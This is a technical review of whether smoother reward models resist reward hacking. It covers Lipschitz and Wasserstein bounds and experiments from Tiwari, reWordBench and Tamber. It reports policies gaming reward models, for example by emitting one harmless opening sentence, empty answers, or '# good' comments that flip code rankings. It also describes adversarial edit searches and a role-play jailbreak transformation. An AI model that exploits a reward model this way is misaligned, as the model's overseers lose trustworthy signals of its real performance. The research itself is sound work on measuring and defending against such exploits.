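The minimum number of edits needed for a flip is usually impractical to find because there are too many combinations to check. A 200-token response and a vocabulary of 100,000 allow 20 million single-token replacements and about 200 trillion double ones. A search may find a flip after eight edits when two would have been enough, or miss every flip that exists, so a weaker search makes the model look smoother. Cohen and colleagues point out that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had seemed to work.

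Tiwari and colleagues ran a gradient-guided search for real tokens that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions. Adding 100 tokens raised the average score from Skywork-1.5B from 0.24 to 0.95, and the same tokens raised eight other flawed solutions from 0.31 to 0.92. The score from the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. With Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, even the best 100-token sequence found lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.44. Tiwari and colleagues concluded that this model resists optimisation entirely and credited its scoring rule, which takes the lowest score of any step in a solution. But when they trained a policy against the same model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps. The policy could write any text, whereas the token search could only add to an existing solution.

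Around the best 100-token sequence the search found for Skywork-1.5B, the volume under the score surface was 2.2 times as large as around random tokens, which Tiwari and colleagues interpret as a wide peak. The score is fairly flat near the top of a wide peak, so a local sensitivity test there could make the reward model look smooth even though every score in the area is undeserved.

A search can also raise the score by improving the response, in which case the increase is deserved. To avoid confusing deserved and undeserved increases, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) verifies that an altered solution's correctness has changed before checking whether its score rose.

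### Random edits

Researchers can measure smoothness without access to the model's weights by changing characters or words at random, scoring the edited text and averaging the size of the score changes. The largest score change in the sample is a lower bound on L, usually a weak one.

Suppose one in 10,000 single-character edits raises the score by 3 and the others change it by 0.05. The average change is almost exactly 0.05, and a sample of 100 edits has a 1% chance of including one that raises the score by 3. The average accurately describes the effect of accidental typos, but it is a poor guide to what happens when a policy is trained against the reward model, because training reinforces whatever edits raise the score.

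### Dividing by the spread

Measured score changes, like L, can be compared between reward models only relative to the spread of each model's scores. In the made-up example below, two reward models score four responses to one prompt, then a reworded copy of each response.

| Response | Model A, original | Model A, reworded | Model B, original | Model B, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
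| 2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 3 | −2.0 | −1.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| 4 | −6.0 | −7.0 | −0.6 | −0.4 |
| Average change | | 0.9 | | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation | 4.47 | | 0.447 | |
| Change ÷ deviation | | 0.20 | | 0.45 |

Model A's raw sensitivity is 4.5 times model B's, but when sensitivity is normalised by the spread of scores, model B is more than twice as sensitive as model A. The normalised figure is the better guide here because rewording leaves model A's ranking unchanged but makes model B score response 2 above response 1, so best-of-4 selection would pick a different response.

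*reWordBench* compares raw rewards across models by using the logistic function to map them into the range from 0 to 1. This does not solve the problem, because the function compresses differences between extreme scores but keeps differences between moderate scores nearly in proportion. A model with extreme scores therefore looks smoother than it is. For example, model A's fall from 6.0 to 5.0 becomes a fall of 0.004, while model B's fall from 0.6 to 0.3 becomes a fall of 0.07.

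### Meaning-preserving rewrites in reWordBench

reWordBench, by researchers at Meta and MIT, is the largest set of rewriting tests in this literature. It takes RewardBench, a standard collection of prompts with one preferred and one rejected response each, and applies 28 transformations that should not change which response is better. Nine follow fixed templates, such as adding quotation marks or encoding the prompt in a simple cipher. Ten imitate natural noise, including paraphrases, typos and translation into Spanish and back. The other nine target code, mathematics or safety.

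One transformation in the natural-noise group converts text to speech and back. It turned the answer "Dolphin and shark" into "Dolphin in Shark", which a careful judge would score lower. The researchers therefore counted how often each reward model still preferred the right response after the change, assuming that the damage affects both responses about equally. Their main results concern stable rankings more than smooth scores. They also found that some transformations hardly affected accuracy but changed the scores drastically.

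The tests covered ten of the top open models on RewardBench as of December 2024. Seven output a score and have 3 to 27 billion parameters. The other three are language models of 8 or 70 billion parameters that read both responses and name the better one. The published version of the paper adds GPT-4o. The table gives the range across the ten open models for some of the changes.

| Transformation | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Models below 50% |
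|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces around punctuation | 71–93% | 69–92% | 0 |
| One character deleted in 30% of words | 75–92% | 72–90% | 0 |
| Answer formats swapped (mathematics) | 55–98% | 53–95% | 0 |
| Preferred response quoted before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it | 71–95% | 44–87% | 1 |
| Prompt in a cipher that shifts letters by two | 71–95% | 19–80% | 1 |
| A role-play prompt that asks for unfiltered answers (safety) | 82–93% | 8–96% | 2 |
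| Other response's code added after the final return | 70–99% | 13–81% | 7 |
| "# bad" after each line of the right code, "# good" after each line of the wrong code | 70–99% | 10–63% | 8 |

Choosing at random would give 50%, so a result of 10% means that the comments nearly always decided the ranking. With "# bad" after the lines of both responses, accuracy was between 60% and 99%, and for several models it hardly changed, so the damage came from the comments differing between the two responses. A policy could exploit this by writing "# good" after each line of its code. A correct program with a silly comment is still better than a wrong program, even if a false comment makes code worse.

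Eight of the 28 transformations, including the cipher and the role-play prompt, change only the prompt. They reveal brittleness, but a policy does not choose its prompts, so it cannot exploit them in the same way. The other 20 are more relevant to input smoothness. None of the 28 comes from a search against a particular model, and the researchers expect such a search to cause larger drops.

### The paraphrase penalty

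The same researchers then trained a reward model to score paraphrases alike. Each training example has a response y with a human rating s, and a language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, wrote a paraphrase ỹ. The loss is

(r(x, y) − s)² + α · (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

with α = 10 in the main experiments. For comparison, they trained another model with the paraphrases as extra data, so that its loss was (r(x, y) − s)² + (r(x, ỹ) − s)². Suppose the rating is 3 and the model scores the two versions 2.6 and 3.4. The extra-data loss is only 0.32, but the penalised loss is 6.56. If the model scores both versions 2.0, the extra-data loss is 2 and the penalised loss is 1. The penalty thus favours a consistent error over two smaller, opposite ones.

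| Category | Ordinary training, before → after rewrites | Paraphrase penalty, before → after rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 78.3% | 90.5% → 82.6% |
| Difficult chat | 70.6% → 54.1% | 66.4% → 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% → 75.3% | 78.9% → 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 65.9% | 84.9% → 69.1% |

The penalty roughly halved the drop in accuracy in both chat categories, and the extra-data model's drop was in between. Some of the improvement is only apparent, because the penalised model was less accurate on the original inputs. In chat, the drop shrank by 7.4 points, of which 4.3 came from higher accuracy on rewritten inputs and 3.1 from lower accuracy on the originals. In safety, the penalised model's smaller drop was not a real gain, because it was less accurate on both the original and rewritten inputs.

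Training on paraphrases also helped with other transformations. In chat, the drop on all the others fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. On the test that quotes the preferred response before the prompt, the drop fell from 57 points with no penalty to 17 at α = 10 and 8 at α = 20. Oddly, the drop on paraphrases of the difficult chat examples barely changed, from 6.6 to 6.4 points.

The researchers also used both reward models to pick the best of 64 responses and to pick training examples for a new policy. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, acting as judge, preferred the penalised model's results in up to 59% of cases. This judge had also written the training paraphrases, so the penalised model may have learned some of its preferences. In a smaller sample of 100 to 250 pairs per setting, in which the two responses differed in length by at most three tokens, the same judge gave the penalised model win rates of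 58%, 57% and 52%. A second judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, gave 50%, 54% and 47%. The 95% margin of error at these sample sizes is 6 to 10 points, so the second judge's figures are compatible with no difference. Best-of-64 is also light optimisation, at 3.2 nats of KL divergence by the usual formula. The experiment suggests a modest gain in quality at best, and it does not show whether the penalty would delay the fall in true reward under stronger optimisation.

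### Harmless and harmful changes compared

A reward model that gave every response the same score would pass every rewording test, so a smoothness test should also include changes that deserve a lower score. Tiwari and colleagues did this for process reward models by having GPT-4o alter thousands of mathematical solutions in eight ways, four harmless and four harmful. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model.

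| Change | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption in the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| No question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changes either model's scores, but each model also misses some serious faults. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the models detect fluent, mathematical-sounding text more than correct reasoning.

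A few details weaken the comparison. The researchers inspected by hand the pairs whose scores moved by more than 0.5 and removed those with confounding factors. For the harmless changes, this can make the models look smoother, because the researchers did not check pairs with smaller score movements in the same way. Some of the inserted assumptions may leave the answer correct, so a small drop in score could be justified. For unrelated questions, the main text describes a peak near −0.8 for Skywork and almost no change for Qwen, which is hard to reconcile with the averages in the table.

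In the next experiment, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained on competition problems with the process reward model's score as its only reward. With Skywork-1.5B as the reward model, the score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers never rose above 4%. A policy this small might have failed at these problems under any reward, but its wrong solutions should not have scored 0.8. With the Qwen model, the policy ended up writing only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This sentence contains no wrong step, so its lowest step score is high.

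To find out how much of the Skywork gain came from style, Tiwari and colleagues reworded the trained policy's solutions to a new set of problems. The starting policy's average score was 0.246, and the trained policy's was 0.641. Rewording lowered the trained policy's score to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain. A reward model that was perfectly smooth under rewording might have prevented that part. Most of the remaining 57% was probably undeserved too, since accuracy in training had stayed near zero.

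The rewording lowered these scores by 0.17, compared with 0.02 in the earlier test on ordinary solutions. The two figures come from Skywork models of different sizes, which may explain part of the gap. But training also selects for whatever wording the reward model scores highly, and rewording removes that wording. Smoothness measured on ordinary responses may therefore overstate smoothness on a trained policy's responses, so researchers should test both.

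Even repeated testing of this kind can miss an exploit that is far from any ordinary solution. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a policy trained only on a process reward model's score collapsed after about 30 iterations into empty or extremely short answers, which the reward model scored highly. No test of small edits or paraphrases would turn a worked solution into such an answer, because that requires deleting nearly all of the text.

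## The argument that smoothness leaves fewer exploits

The argument for smooth reward models is logically valid, but its premises are disputed. A reward model should be roughly right on the responses that annotators have labelled. If neither its score nor the true reward can change quickly, the score must stay close to the true reward near those responses. A policy that stays near them therefore cannot find a badly overrated response.

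### The distance bound

For a single prompt x, the premises are:

1. At every labelled response, the score differs from the true reward by at most e₀.
2. The score changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the true reward by at most L*.
3. Every response that the policy produces lies within a distance d of some labelled response.

Let y be one of the policy's responses and y₀ the nearest labelled one. Moving from y₀ to y can raise the score by at most L · d and lower the true reward by at most L* · d. The overestimate at y is therefore limited to

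r(x, y) − r*(x, y) ≤ e₀ + (L + L*) · d

A response that the model overrates by δ must lie at least (δ − e₀)/(L + L*) away from every labelled response. Take e₀ = 0.2, L* = 1 and δ = 2. With L = 9, the nearest possible exploit is 0.18 away, and with L = 2 it is 0.6 away. Even with L = 0 the formula gives only 1.8, because the true reward can still fall as the policy moves away. A model with L = 0 also gives every response the same score, so e₀ could stay at 0.2 only if the labelled responses were almost equally good.

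Reducing L usually makes a reward model somewhat less accurate at the labelled responses. In this example, the model with L = 2 can lose some accuracy and still keep its advantage over the model with L = 9, as long as its e₀ does not rise above 1.46.

The guarantee for classifiers, which *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) also describes, needs no assumption about L* because it already assumes that a small perturbation doesn't change the right answer.

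Smoothness can push exploits further away, but it can't eliminate them. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates a theorem that Skalse and colleagues published in 2022 about pairs of reward functions. A pair is unhackable if no change of policy raises one reward while lowering the other. If the set of available policies is rich enough, the only unhackable pairs are those that rank all policies identically and trivial ones, such as a pair in which one reward is the same for every policy. A second theorem shows that other unhackable pairs exist when the set of policies is finite. So with a rich set of policies, a smoother reward model that still ranks some policies wrongly remains hackable, and a developer can hope at most for smaller losses.

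### The same argument for a whole policy

The distance bound covers one response at a time. The version for a whole policy uses the Wasserstein distance W between two probability distributions. To compute W, multiply each amount of probability moved by the distance it moves, add up the results, and take the smallest total among all the ways of turning one distribution into the other. If training shifts half of a policy's probability to responses 0.6 away and leaves the rest in place, W is 0.3.

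The cheapest plan pairs each response of the trained policy π with a response of the starting policy π₀. The scores in a pair differ by at most L times their distance, so averaging over the pairs gives

E_π[r] − E_π₀[r] ≤ L · W(π, π₀)

This is one half of a result called Kantorovich-Rubinstein duality. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the full result, that W equals the largest difference in averages possible for a function with Lipschitz constant 1. Therefore, no tighter limit holds for all smooth scores.

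The average true reward can fall by at most L* · W for the same reason. Combining the two limits gives

E_π[r − r*] ≤ E_π₀[r − r*] + (L + L*) · W(π, π₀)

Suppose a reward model overrates ordinary responses by 0.2 and exploits by 2, and the exploits lie 0.6 away from the ordinary responses. If training moves half of the policy's probability to the exploits, W is 0.3 and the average overestimate becomes 1.1. With L = 2 and L* = 1, the bound is 0.2 + (2 + 1) × 0.3, which is also 1.1, so the worst case is attainable. With L = 9 and the same W, the bound would be 3.2.

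The limit on the score gain applies to good responses as well as bad ones. If a correct answer lies 0.5 away from a typical wrong one and deserves 3 more points, a reward model with Lipschitz constant L = 2 can score it at most 1 point higher. Training then favors the correct answer less strongly than it should.

These premises also do not guarantee that training improves the true reward. The true gain is the score gain minus the growth in the average overestimate. With L = 2, L* = 1 and W = 0.3, the score can rise by at most 0.6, while the overestimate can grow by up to 0.9. Even if the score rises by the full 0.6, the true reward may fall by 0.3. This is L* · W, the largest fall that the true reward's own smoothness allows, so the reward model's smoothness does not strengthen the guarantee. To guarantee an improvement, the error r − r* would have to change more slowly than the score. Smoothness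 alone does not ensure this, because it does not require the reward model to get the differences between responses mostly right.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) assumes that the score correlates with the true reward, which is closer to that requirement. It proves that the true gain is at least the score minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the policy has moved. Even this guarantee can be too weak to be useful. The paper constructs a case where some policy improves on the starting policy in both score and true reward, but the guaranteed gain is never above zero.

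### Published versions of the argument

No published source seems to contain the whole argument for reward models that score text, but most of its steps have appeared elsewhere. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses the same duality to bound the reward an agent loses by not knowing its environment, assuming the reward function is Lipschitz. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) applies the duality to agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It calls the Lipschitz assumption "indispensable" because without it, a small error in the predicted state could cause an arbitrarily large error in value.

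*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) shows that when situations vary continuously, two reward functions can agree on average and still differ by any amount in situations that have zero probability under the data. A policy that seeks out those situations, as in reward hacking, could lose any amount of true reward. The paper rules this out by assuming Lipschitz rewards, then bounds the loss using the difference between the two functions and a relaxed form of the Wasserstein distance.

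For language models, the closest theory is a bound that Ackermann and colleagues derived by assuming the true reward is Lipschitz. Under that assumption, steep changes in a reward model's score imply errors, but a score that changes gradually can still be wrong.

### When a KL penalty keeps the policy close

Developers usually penalise the KL divergence and rarely measure W. The KL divergence depends on how much the probabilities of responses change but not on how far apart the responses are, so whether penalising it limits W depends on the starting policy.

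In the simplest case, any two responses lie within some distance D of each other. W is then at most D times the share of probability that moves, and Pinsker's inequality limits this share to √(KL/2). The limit is 10% at 0.02 nats, but it reaches 100% at 2 nats, where it is uninformative. For best-of-n, *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) gives a direct formula for the limit, which is 78% for n = 16 and 99% for n = 1,000.

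Mroueh also derives a limit that remains informative at larger divergences. It requires sub-Gaussian scores, which means roughly that extreme scores under the starting policy are no more common than in a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The average score can then rise by at most σ · √(2 · KL). If the same condition holds for every function with Lipschitz constant 1, duality turns this into a limit on the distance:

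W(π, π₀) ≤ σ · √(2 · KL)

With σ = 0.5 and a divergence of 8 nats, about the same as best-of-8,192 sampling, W is at most 2. The score can then rise by up to 4 if L = 2 and by up to 18 if L = 9.

This limit fails if the starting policy gives very distant responses more probability than a normal distribution would. Suppose a response 1,000 units away has a probability of one in a million, and training raises it to 1%. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but W is about 10. If the response is instead a million units away and training raises its probability from 10⁻¹² to 0.01%, the KL divergence is smaller, at 0.002 nats, but W is ten times as large, at about 100.

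*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a similar result for errors in the reward. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are fairly common, some policies reach arbitrarily high scores under a KL penalty while being no better than the starting policy. If the errors are light-tailed, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high true reward. Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of existing reward models and found them consistent with the light-tailed case. Real texts also have a maximum length, so edit distances between them are finite. In practice, a KL limit too loose to help is therefore a bigger risk than an infinite distance.

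KL divergence can also be large when the distance is tiny. If the starting policy writes "colour" once in a million times and the trained policy always does, the divergence is 13.8 nats for a change of one character. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* makes a related point about ranking methods by divergence: a small shift can concentrate probability on a nearby exploit, while a large one can lead to responses that the scorer judges accurately.

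A KL penalty must also be strong enough to have an effect. Ackermann and colleagues note that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo, two families of open language models, left the penalty out for tasks with rule-based rewards. A developer who leaves it out can't rely on it to support the third premise.

### Penalising the distance itself

A defender of the argument can replace KL if it is the wrong measure. *Semantic-aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) replaces the token-level KL penalty with a Wasserstein distance, which it approximates because the exact distance takes too long to compute for a large vocabulary. But the method compares distributions over single tokens, while W in the bound compares distributions over whole responses. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) instead constrains the policy in a latent space that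 the reward model learns, which leaves the policy freer to change its wording.

*Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest link to smoothness. It proves that maximising the score minus β · W is the same as maximising the score against an adversary who may distort it by any error that changes by at most β per unit of distance. Distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two sentence embeddings.

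If β exceeds the score's own Lipschitz constant, the penalty for any move away from the starting policy is larger than the gain in score, so the best policy is the starting one. The method can help only if the real errors change more slowly than the score does at its steepest.

Ichihara and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty on 128 responses per prompt from a 7-billion-parameter model. They combined five proxy reward models with three sets of prompts, and used another reward model as the judge. The version that the theorem covers made almost no difference, winning between 49.5% and 51.2% of comparisons with plain best-of-n in all 15 settings. A simpler version that picks a single response won between 49% and 52.5% in 13 settings, and 57.1% and 62.2% in the other two. In those two, the proxy's ranking hardly matched the judge's (rank correlations of 0.14 and 0.09), and choosing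 a response at random won 46.3% and 52.7% of comparisons with best-of-n. The penalty seems to have helped there mainly by reducing the influence of a nearly useless score. Ichihara and colleagues did not check whether the proxies' errors met the Lipschitz condition.

### Covering the responses with labels

The first premise requires accurate scores, but most annotators provide only comparisons. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) argues that Bradley-Terry training captures which response people prefer but not by how much. The error r − r* can therefore grow without limit even when the training loss is as low as possible. The paper suggests also collecting the strength of preferences. Developers could then come closer to measuring e₀.

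Labeled responses must also lie close to everything the policy might write. Even if each one covered every response that differs from it in up to half its tokens, covering all 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible 200-token responses would take at least 10⁴⁴¹ labels.

A defender can reply that a policy produces only a tiny fraction of these texts. If its plausible responses to a prompt vary along k independent dimensions and fill a ball of radius 1, covering them with balls of radius ρ takes at least (1/ρ)ᵏ labels. In the earlier example, reducing L from 9 to 2 raised the safe distance ρ from 0.18 to 0.6. For k = 10, that change lowers the minimum from about 28 million labels to 165. This argument is probably the best theoretical case for smoothness. For k = 100, however, even the smoother model needs at least 10²² labels, and nobody knows which k describes a real policy's responses.

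These counts are for one prompt, and many training prompts have no labelled responses. The argument can include those prompts if distance also covers changes to the prompt, but then both the score and the true reward must change gradually as the prompt changes. The true reward does not always do so, because adding "not" to a question can reverse which answer is right.

The bound for whole policies requires far fewer labels. Developers don't have to cover the space with labeled responses if they can estimate W and the average overestimate on the starting policy's responses, and a random sample is enough to estimate that average. They still need values for L and L*, and L* describes a quantity that nobody observes.

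*Incorporating Surrogate Gradient Norm to Improve Offline Optimization Techniques* (2025) gives another argument that doesn't require covering the inputs. The assumption is that some small change to a learned model's weights would turn it into the true objective. If no change of that size alters the model's predictions much, they must already be close to the true objective. *Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (2025) measures the same kind of stability by the probability that a random perturbation shifts the model's average output by more than a threshold. The reasoning resembles the distance bound, with weights in place of responses, and has a similar gap because nobody can check that such a small change in weights would produce the true objective.

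Smoothing may not replace labels. Aouad and colleagues ask how much reward gain a given number of comparisons can support, regardless of how the reward model is built from them. Such a limit would also apply to smooth reward models, unless the smoothness of the true reward provides information that the analysis leaves out.

### Steep changes in true reward

The second premise limits how fast the true reward can change, as well as the score. If one wrong digit ruins a proof, L* per edit is large, and reducing L does less to push exploits away. With L* = 10 instead of 1 in the earlier example, reducing L from 9 to 2 increases the distance to the nearest possible exploit from 0.095 to 0.15, a factor of 1.6 compared with 3.3 before. A smooth score can also create exploits around such a proof, because it cannot fall as fast as the true reward.

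One reply is that the bound uses L* only to limit how far the true reward can fall from a labelled response to a new one. Steep rises are harmless, so correcting the one wrong digit in a bad proof causes no problem. The objection still applies to steep falls, which can happen when a policy introduces an error into a good proof.

Another reply is to choose a distance that places a correct proof far from an incorrect one. This makes L* small by construction, but computing the distance then requires detecting the error. A network that could do that reliably could probably also score the proof correctly, so smoothness would add little.

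The premise is more plausible for some physical tasks. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) studies reward models that estimate progress from images, and observes that states closer to a goal often deserve higher rewards. Its training loss therefore penalises score changes out of proportion to the change in state, which discourages sudden spikes. A robot arm that has moved a centimetre towards a cup has usually made about a centimetre of progress. Adding a sentence to an essay has a less predictable effect, because it may improve the essay, weaken it or complete it.

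### A policy that travels far

The distance bound loosens as the policy moves away from the labelled responses. With e₀ = 0.2, L = 2 and L* = 1, it allows an overestimate of 3.2 at a distance of 1 and 15.2 at a distance of 5. If scores normally span a few points, the second figure is too large to rule anything out. Some exploits that policies find in practice are far from any labelled response.

A penalty can keep the policy from moving far, but the policy then misses better responses that are farther away. Another option is to label new responses from the policy as it changes, so that the labelled data keeps up with it. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, repeated rounds of labelling reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it.

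A defender can also lower the scores of distant responses directly. This idea comes from offline model-based optimisation, in which researchers fit a model to existing designs and use it to search for better ones without testing any. *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) runs gradient ascent from the training designs to find inputs that the model may overrate, then trains the model to score them lower. This limits overestimation without requiring a small slope. The paper acknowledges that the model may start to underrate ordinary designs too. In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) leave the scores unchanged and restrict the search to regions where the model is reliable, adjusting the strength of the restriction as the search proceeds.

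Both methods could be combined with smoothing. But if they are what prevents exploits at large distances, the small Lipschitz constant does not explain why those exploits are absent.

### Narrow spikes and wide bumps

A one-dimensional example shows which errors smoothing removes. Suppose all responses lie along a line of length 100 and are equally good, so every difference in score is an error. The reward model scores them 0 except at a spike of height 5 and width 0.1 and, far from it, a bump of height 2 and width 4. Smoothing replaces each score with the average over a window of width 1.

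A window that contains the whole spike averages 5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the spike shrinks to a tenth of its height. A window around the middle of the bump lies entirely inside it, so the average there is still 2. The highest score on the line falls from 5 to 2, and the best-scoring response is now in the bump.

Smoothing reduces the largest overestimate by more than half, but it barely changes how many responses the model overrates. The total length where the overestimate is at least 1 falls only from 4.1 to 4.0. If the threshold is 0.4 instead, smoothing widens the region above it at the spike from 0.1 to 0.94.

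The benefit also depends on how strong the optimisation is. If the starting policy spreads its responses evenly along the line, the spike has a probability of 0.1%, like the exploits in the earlier best-of-n example. Best-of-16 rarely samples the spike, so smoothing reduces the average overestimate of the selected response only from 1.02 to 0.99. Best-of-1,000 usually samples it, and smoothing reduces the average overestimate from 3.9 to 2.0. Light optimisation mostly finds wide errors, which smoothing leaves in place. Smoothing helps more under strong optimisation, which also finds narrow errors, but the remaining wide errors limit the benefit.

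The height of a spike matters even more with a KL penalty, because a response's odds grow exponentially with its score. At β = 1, the original spike multiplies a response's odds relative to a fairly scored one by 148, while the smoothed spike multiplies them by 1.6.

*RoMA* (2021) applies this idea to offline model-based optimisation. According to the paper, ordinary gradient ascent on a learned objective easily finds inputs whose predicted value is far from the true value. RoMA first trains the objective with Gaussian smoothing, which averages over nearby inputs much like the window above. It then adjusts the model throughout the search to keep it smooth around each intermediate solution. This targets spikes near the search path but would not remove a wide bump.

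The premises of the distance bound allow wide bumps. A triangular bump of height 2 and width 4 has a slope of 1, so a reward model with L = 1 can contain it, provided that no labelled response lies inside it to reveal the error. A preference for long answers might produce such a bump, since the undeserved credit could grow a little with every added sentence. A single token that raises the score by several points would produce a spike instead. The theory cannot establish whether wide bumps or spikes are more common in real reward models.

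## Smoother text reward models under optimisation

Few experiments have tested whether smoother scores reduce exploitation in text. In the most direct one, presented at ICML 2026, Tamber and colleagues trained reward models to withstand several kinds of altered input and counted the edits needed to reverse the models' rankings. They then trained policies against some of these models. Those policies drifted less from their starting point than policies trained on an ordinary reward model, and a language-model judge slightly preferred their answers. However, the reward models used to train those policies combined four training methods, and the method closest to input smoothness had little measurable effect when used alone.

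### Training on altered inputs

Tamber and colleagues trained reward models from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two public collections of preference pairs, and tried five additions to the ordinary preference loss. One is the embedding perturbation described earlier, which shifts the embeddings within a ball of radius ε to raise the preference loss, then trains the reward model on the shifted input.

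For a small ε, the worst perturbation in the ball raises the loss by about

ε · (1 − p) · ‖∇m‖

where p is the probability that the model gives to the annotator's choice, m is the margin, and ∇m is the margin's gradient with respect to the embeddings. The method therefore acts roughly like a penalty on steep margins. The factor 1 − p makes the penalty weak for pairs that the model already ranks with confidence: it is 0.38 at a margin of 0.5 but only 0.05 at a margin of 3. Training can thus reduce the penalty just by widening margins.

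Three other methods multiply the one-sided penalty described earlier by a weight w. One method corrupts the copy with simple edits to characters and words, another with token swaps chosen using the reward model's gradient, and the third with an unrelated sentence that a language model blends into the text. At medium strength, w was 0.5 for the simple edits and token swaps, and 2 for the inserted sentences. With w at 0.5, an edit that raised the score by 0.8 would add 0.32 to the loss, about as much as a correctly ranked pair with a margin of 1.

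The fifth method, paraphrase matching, works like the regulariser in *reWordBench*. Its weight at medium strength was only about 0.001, so a score difference of 0.8 between a response and its rewording would add 0.0006 to the loss.

The combined method uses everything except paraphrase matching, which Tamber and colleagues left out because it had added little robustness. Training a combined reward model with 3 billion parameters took about nine hours on four H100 processors, so compute is not a major obstacle at this size.

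### How many edits the rankings withstood

Tamber and colleagues measured robustness on 100 prompts from RewardBench 2, a benchmark with one preferred and three rejected responses per prompt. They used only prompts for which every evaluated model scored the preferred response highest. An automated search then edited each of the 300 rejected responses for up to 512 steps. The search succeeded if the edited response outscored the preferred one.

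The searches used simple edits, gradient-guided swaps or masked-model swaps. In masked-model swaps, a language model trained to fill in blanks proposes the replacement words, which leaves the text more readable. A separate test inserted an unrelated sentence into the preferred response and counted how often the response's score rose. The table gives success rates against the 3-billion-parameter reward models at medium strength, with the average number of edits per successful attack in brackets.

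| Training | Simple edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Embedding perturbation | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Simple edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
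| Paraphrase matching | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

The combined method nearly tripled the number of simple edits and gradient-guided swaps that an attack needed. Most of this gain probably comes from the edit penalties, because training on either type of change alone did almost as well against that type.

Embedding perturbation lowered the success rate of simple edits by 4.3 percentage points, or 13 of the 300 responses. This is within the margin of error, which is about 4.5 points if the responses are treated as independent. The increase in the number of edits looks more favourable, as attacks needed 31% to 51% more than against the ordinary model, but the results at other training strengths cast doubt on this gain too. The next table shows the average number of simple edits per successful attack, which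 was 98 for the ordinary model.

| Training | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | 156 | 256 | 408 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 144 | 226 | 403 |
| Inserted sentences | 128 | 163 | 169 |
| Embedding perturbation | 161 | 148 | 168 |
| Paraphrase matching | 158 | 128 | 121 |

Every method beats the ordinary model even at its weakest setting. For paraphrase matching, that setting has a weight of about 0.0005, which should hardly affect training, so much of the gap between 98 and roughly 150 may come from something other than the penalty, such as chance variation between training runs. The number keeps rising as training gets stronger with the edit penalties, but it stays about level with embedding perturbation, even though the radius of the ball grows sixteenfold. Against the other two searches, the number for embedding perturbation rises slightly with the radius, from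 113 to 132 gradient-guided swaps and from 58 to 67 masked-model swaps.

Tamber and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.40 between the strength of embedding perturbation and robustness to simple edits. They counted the ordinary model as strength zero, so the jump from there to the weakest setting could produce much of that correlation. The correlations for the two edit penalties are 0.92 and 0.91.

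Embedding perturbation also gave no reliable protection against inserted sentences. They succeeded 3.97% of the time at the weak setting, 1.99% at medium and 4.01% at strong, compared with 2.33% for the ordinary model. This is unsurprising, because an inserted sentence adds new vectors to the input, while the perturbation ball contains only changes to existing ones. Training on inserted sentences almost eliminated the problem. At medium strength, it also protected against all three kinds of edit slightly better than embedding perturbation did.

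No method gave much protection against masked-model swaps, which still succeeded 97% of the time against the combined model. This matters because a policy that starts from fluent text is more likely to find readable exploits than garbled ones. Some of the higher scores may be justified, however, since a swapped word can improve a bad answer. Tamber and colleagues raise this possibility for small increases after single swaps.

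These edit counts measure flip distances, so a model with wide margins can do well even if its scores are no smoother. Tamber and colleagues also ran a test that does not involve the margin, checking whether a single change raised the score above the original. The combined model did well on this test too, except against masked-model swaps, where failures remained common. But the test counts only whether the score rises, so it does not measure the slope relative to the spread of scores.
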